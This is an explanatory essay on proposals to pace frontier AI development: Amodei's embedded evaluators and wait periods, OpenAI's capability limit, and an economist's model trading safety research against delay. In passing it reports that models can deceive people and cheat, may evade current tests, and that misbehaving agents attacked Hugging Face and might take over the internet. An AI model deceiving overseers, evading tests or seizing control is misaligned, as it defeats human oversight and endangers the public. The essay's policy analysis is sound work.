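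Bostrom wrote that the rule can be used only to tell when average life expectancy rises, not to decide which risks are acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that it would create extreme inequality between the people killed and the lucky survivors. The distinction between killing and allowing is less clear for the people who launch the system, since they would knowingly do something that might kill everyone. His later models lower the numbers but don't remove the problem. A launch with a 19% risk of extinction has the same expected death toll as one certain to kill about 1.5 billion people.

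## Slowing development instead of stopping it

A delay can prevent more deaths than it causes only if people use it to make AI safer. The same is true of pacing, the slower development that Amodei and several other executives now support. The delays that companies had announced by early December 2026 would probably postpone dangerous AI by days or weeks, too little to affect patients much or make AI much safer. A slowdown of a year or more could greatly reduce the risk if safety research is productive enough, but nobody has measured how productive it is.

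### Amodei's September plan

When campaigners proposed a six-month pause in 2023, Amodei saw nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own, or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can act on their own and deceive people, so researchers can catch one cheating, look for the cause and test a remedy.

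NDTV Profit lists four uses he has in mind for the extra time. Companies would fix weaknesses in how they train, isolate and monitor models. Researchers would work on alignment and on interpretability, which means finding out what happens inside a model. They would also work on better tests, because powerful models may evade the current ones.

He also thinks there is less time left. Weeks before his November essay, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. In September, Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. If he is right, models have only recently become useful to study and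 will soon become very dangerous, so the best period for slowing down may be short.

His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outsiders, such as METR, lasting access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model.
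2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, and prepare for secret cheating.

The evaluators come first because companies won't trust an agreement to slow down if nobody can check compliance. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and OpenAI soon promised the same. By November evaluators had started work at Anthropic, but thezvi reports that the companies haven't given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

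Amodei's second suggested step is checkpoints. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need to show evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. For example, if a model could break into well-protected computers, its developer might have to show that the model never tries to leave its test environment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should start setting standards voluntarily, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly.

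### What he added in November

The September essay didn't specify how much slower companies should go. On 30 November Amodei gave figures and five principles for a federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that the law would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and admit government-approved testers and embedded evaluators. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

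The fourth principle is to limit how fast companies can use AI to build new AI. Companies already use models for routine research jobs, such as writing code to filter data. In the extreme case, which Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement and considers dangerous, each model would design its successor without any human involvement or understanding. To keep companies from reaching that point, he would make them wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

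This rule would hold back medicine less than most, because it restricts only the use of a new model to build its successor. Suppose a company finished training a model on 1 January and the model passed its safety tests. A cancer researcher could start using it that week, while the company's engineers would have to build its successor with older models until March. Patients would lose only the benefits they might have gained from getting the successor sooner.

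The fifth principle is pacing. Amodei would block models that cross a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety, which he prefers to capping computing power. He does not propose specific thresholds and would leave a qualified agency to set them.

Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei says the main reasons are to improve alignment and to better protect the model's weights from theft. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are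 to follow.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much these measures would achieve. He works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. His median estimates, all very uncertain, are:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
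| 60 to 90-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, and of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |

The first figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can start the delayed run with better methods. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei concedes in a note that smaller-scale research will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. Lifland thinks his own figure is slightly too low. Even the 60 to 90-day wait would provide less than half a year, but Amodei wants another year or two for alignment research. The rest would have to come from the thresholds, for which he gives no numbers.

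### OpenAI's limit relative to people

In their essay, which OpenAI published the same day, Altman and Brockman write that people might lose control of a system far beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. They therefore want to limit how much more capable than people superintelligence becomes. The limit would rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

Under a slowdown, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first test would be whether people can monitor what the model is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that this has become harder as models have improved.

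OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and one that always gave it a one-in-five chance would have a perplexity of 5. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and plans to publish its progress.

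Perplexity is easy to calculate but a poor measure of danger by itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't change when scientists give a model better tools or a better way of working, although these can make the model much more capable, as they did in Anthropic's protein experiments. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests.

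The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limit or what would happen to a company that broke it, as UA.News points out. Altman calls it a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that preventing superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. A limit on superintelligence also has to bind every developer, so the same objection applies to Altman and Brockman's own proposal.

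### Who gets the computing power

A frontier AI company divides its chips among three uses. Some run existing models for customers, including clinics that check their notes with a language model and biologists who use one to search gene databases. Others are used for capability research, which means training stronger models and finding better methods, and the rest for safety research. A chip can be used for only one of these at a time, so slowing capability research frees chips, and someone has to decide how to reallocate them.

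Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of this choice in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). For illustration, Gan assumes that a company going at full speed puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 45% into serving customers and 5% into safety. Gan also assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because staff learn from watching deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power, so each additional chip adds less than the one before.

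If *s* is the share of computing power for safety research, the speed of learning compared with normal is

0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s*/5%)

| Policy | Customers | Capability research | Safety research | Speed of safety learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 45% | 50% | 5% | 1 |
| Pause, all chips to customers | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Guaranteed shares for customers and safety | 70% | 5% | 25% | 1.6 |
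| Pause, research chips to safety | 45% | 0% | 55% | 2.2 |
| Everything to safety | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.7 |

The second row is the best for hospitals in the short run. They would keep the same model, and the company could serve more than twice as many requests. But safety learning would slow to half its usual speed, so most of the time would be wasted. Moving only the research chips to safety more than doubles the speed of learning without reducing service to customers. Moving the chips that serve customers as well raises it by only about another quarter. On these assumptions, a company can do most of what is possible for safety without turning medical users away.

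### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for development

Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The risk ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe in any month. The AI Futures Project has suggested a ceiling of 1% a month for each company, judged by outside assessors. The deadline limits how late any advance may arrive, because a rival would overtake a company that waited too long. In the scenario, the limit is a 12-month delay relative to full-speed development, which is how long the AI Futures Project estimates the closest rival would need to catch up.

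The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is fast enough. Suppose a new model is four times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger twice. If each halving takes three months, they finish in six months and meet a 12-month deadline. If each takes ten months, they need 20 months, and the regulator has to either miss the deadline or allow a model that exceeds the ceiling.

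In the model, catastrophe means that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The rate of danger at any moment is

*λ* = (*h* + *kv*) × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

Here *h* is the danger of operating the current model, which lasts as long as the model is in use, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and *v* is the speed at which capability grows. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both dangers by the same proportion. Adding up *λ* over the whole period gives *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>.

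In this model, slowing development without learning more about safety raises the risk of catastrophe, because developers take the same dangerous steps but spend longer operating dangerous systems. At full speed, the scenario has a 75% risk of catastrophe, with each of these two sources contributing half of *H*. If developers took twice as long but knew no more about safety at each stage, the risk would rise to about 88%. Slowing down helps only if the safety work removes more risk than the longer exposure adds.

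The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The risk ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be about 57 times that ceiling, so it would have to be halved about 5.8 times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.

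The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 more. If safety research is only *a* times as productive as the scenario assumes, the minimum time becomes 17.2/*a* months, so no policy can keep both promises if *a* is below 0.57. Real policies take somewhat longer than this minimum, because developing the next model also uses computing power.

Gan's solution is for the company to spend the first 12 months putting all its computing power into safety research and developing nothing new. It then follows the original 18-month schedule a year late. Computing power doubles every six months, so by then the company has four times as much and needs only 12.5% of it to keep to the schedule, instead of 50%. The rest continues to go to safety research. The company can keep both promises this way if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed.

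At that productivity, the slowdown reduces the calculated risk of catastrophe from 75% in the full-speed scenario to 8%, which many people would still find intolerable. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

The 13% figure greatly understates the harm to medical users, because they get no service for the first 30 months. The five-year loss looks small because the company has much more computing power, and better models, towards the end. Better software in the fifth year doesn't help a patient whose doctor misses a diagnosis in the first. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the version of the policy with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of learning first, and customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

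These results rest mainly on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on measurements. The project supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk, the rival's 12 months and the number of companies. It also guessed that a system of outside risk assessment would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treated that system as equivalent to a year's pause at the start and worked backwards from the drop in risk to estimate the productivity of safety research. On this estimate, one month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger.

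Other forecasts of the risk are much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Gan reran the scenario at lower risks and got the same minimum productivity, but only because the ceiling fell in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 5% and the ceiling stayed the same, the final model would be only about twice as dangerous as the ceiling allows, and about three months of safety research would be enough, instead of 17.

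The model also assumes that companies obey the rule, that the rival doesn't change its behaviour in response, and that the danger ends once the final system has been built and is still under control.

### When a pause stops paying

A month of safety research does more good early in development, because it makes every later model safer and the models that exist during that month are too weak to do much harm. Late in development, less development remains to benefit from the research, and the company is running a dangerous system during the pause. The following figures come from applying Gan's equations to a one-month pause, with safety research keeping its usual 5% of computing power.

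| When the one-month pause begins | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| At the start | 72% |
| Month 12 | 73% |
| Month 15 | 74% |
| Month 17 | 78% |

A pause stops being worthwhile when another month with the current model adds more danger than that month's research removes from the future. In this scenario, that happens just before month 16, or a little before month 17 if the company moves its research chips to safety work. The company could also switch the dangerous model off during the pause, but customers would then lose access to it.

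The table is based on the assumption that safety research is equally productive throughout. Amodei thinks better models make it more productive, and Bostrom prefers a pause late in development for the same reason. If research in month 15 were about twice as productive as at the start, pausing then would reduce the risk as much as pausing early. But at full speed the danger passes Gan's ceiling in month 13, so a regulator who waited until month 15 would already have broken the first promise.

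### Whether pacing is too weak

In September, Häggström compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow down to about 50, when the driver needed to stop. After the November essay, Häggström thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50 (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He supposes that there might be only six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total.

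Amodei could fairly answer the arithmetic by saying that the 14 days are an experiment and that he wants a law with a much longer wait. The comparison with fog is harder to answer. If slowing down gives researchers time to find the danger, stopping would give them more, so the productivity of safety research can't by itself justify slowing down rather than stopping. Amodei also has to rely on the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states will build it first.

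thezvi wants him to clarify whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would, his disagreement with campaigners is mostly about whether China would take part. If he wouldn't, he must think the benefits, including the medical ones, are worth the remaining risk even when nobody is racing.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. He also prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, rather than Amodei's capability thresholds. An inspector can check how many chips are used for research, whereas enforcing a threshold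 requires someone to judge what a model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough.

### Whether it serves the companies

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run or will see the run begin. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. Meanwhile, it released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

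Those facts suggest that the delay did Anthropic little harm in the short term, and the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches acknowledges that index funds required to buy the shares that day may have caused some of the rise. It also argues that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators with enough access could settle much of that question by checking when training started and whether staff kept to the 14-day rule. But they would also have to decide what counts as safety research, since a project that makes a model easier to steer may also make it more capable.

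The accusation of regulatory capture is older than Amodei's plan. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders weren't pretending. A year later somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and an Anthropic lobbyist promised revisions, some of them to do with whether federal rules would override state laws.

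The economist Alex Tabarrok responds that companies usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. The leak weakens that reply, because the public saw the draft only by accident. Amodei's published principles are harder to call self-serving, because they exempt smaller companies, let states set stricter rules in most areas and keep developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

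A slowdown could also work like a cartel. Suppose two companies each plan to spend $10 billion next year on outdoing the other's model. If both agree to wait, they save the money, and a hospital keeps paying the same price for a weaker model than it would otherwise have had. Amodei asks for limited exemptions from antitrust law so that companies can cooperate on safety, but companies could use those exemptions to present such a deal as safety cooperation.

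The risk of collusion depends on what the companies agree to. The 60 to 90-day wait would be of little use to a cartel, because companies could still sell their new models and compete on price. An agreement to postpone releases would be much more tempting. Having a public agency set the length of any such delay would be safer, because companies couldn't extend it whenever that suited them.

Commercial pressure may be a bigger problem than collusion. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar meeting in California with Boeing's 737 Max. The scientists at Asilomar helped keep research on new DNA methods from getting ahead of safety. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the plane's limitations, and people died as a result. AI companies are in a position much more like Boeing's than like that of the Asilomar scientists.

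### Whether rivals would gain

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead if it set American companies back by the full six weeks. But if Lifland is right that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it would use up almost none of the lead. A delay of a year or two, which Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too.

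Amodei would try to lengthen the American lead over China with tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection against copying. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also considers China too far behind for a slowdown to end Western dominance. They may be right, but a lead that depends on export controls could shrink as China learns to make better chips.

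A careful company can also fall behind its American rivals. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", though it gives no figure. This is still a reason to prefer a law to voluntary delays, because a law would hold back every American frontier company at once.

### How governments have responded

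President Trump rejected the September plan within days because he feared losing ground to China, and Chinese state media attacked it. Both governments have since taken smaller steps. They agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The White House also issued the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he says recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators.

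Congress has moved furthest on the part of the plan aimed at China. Besides the chip-tracking proposal, lawmakers are negotiating over two bills that Anthropic and OpenAI support, The Business Times reports. One would restrict the chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and the other would ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. These measures could give American companies more room to slow down, but none would require any company to do so.
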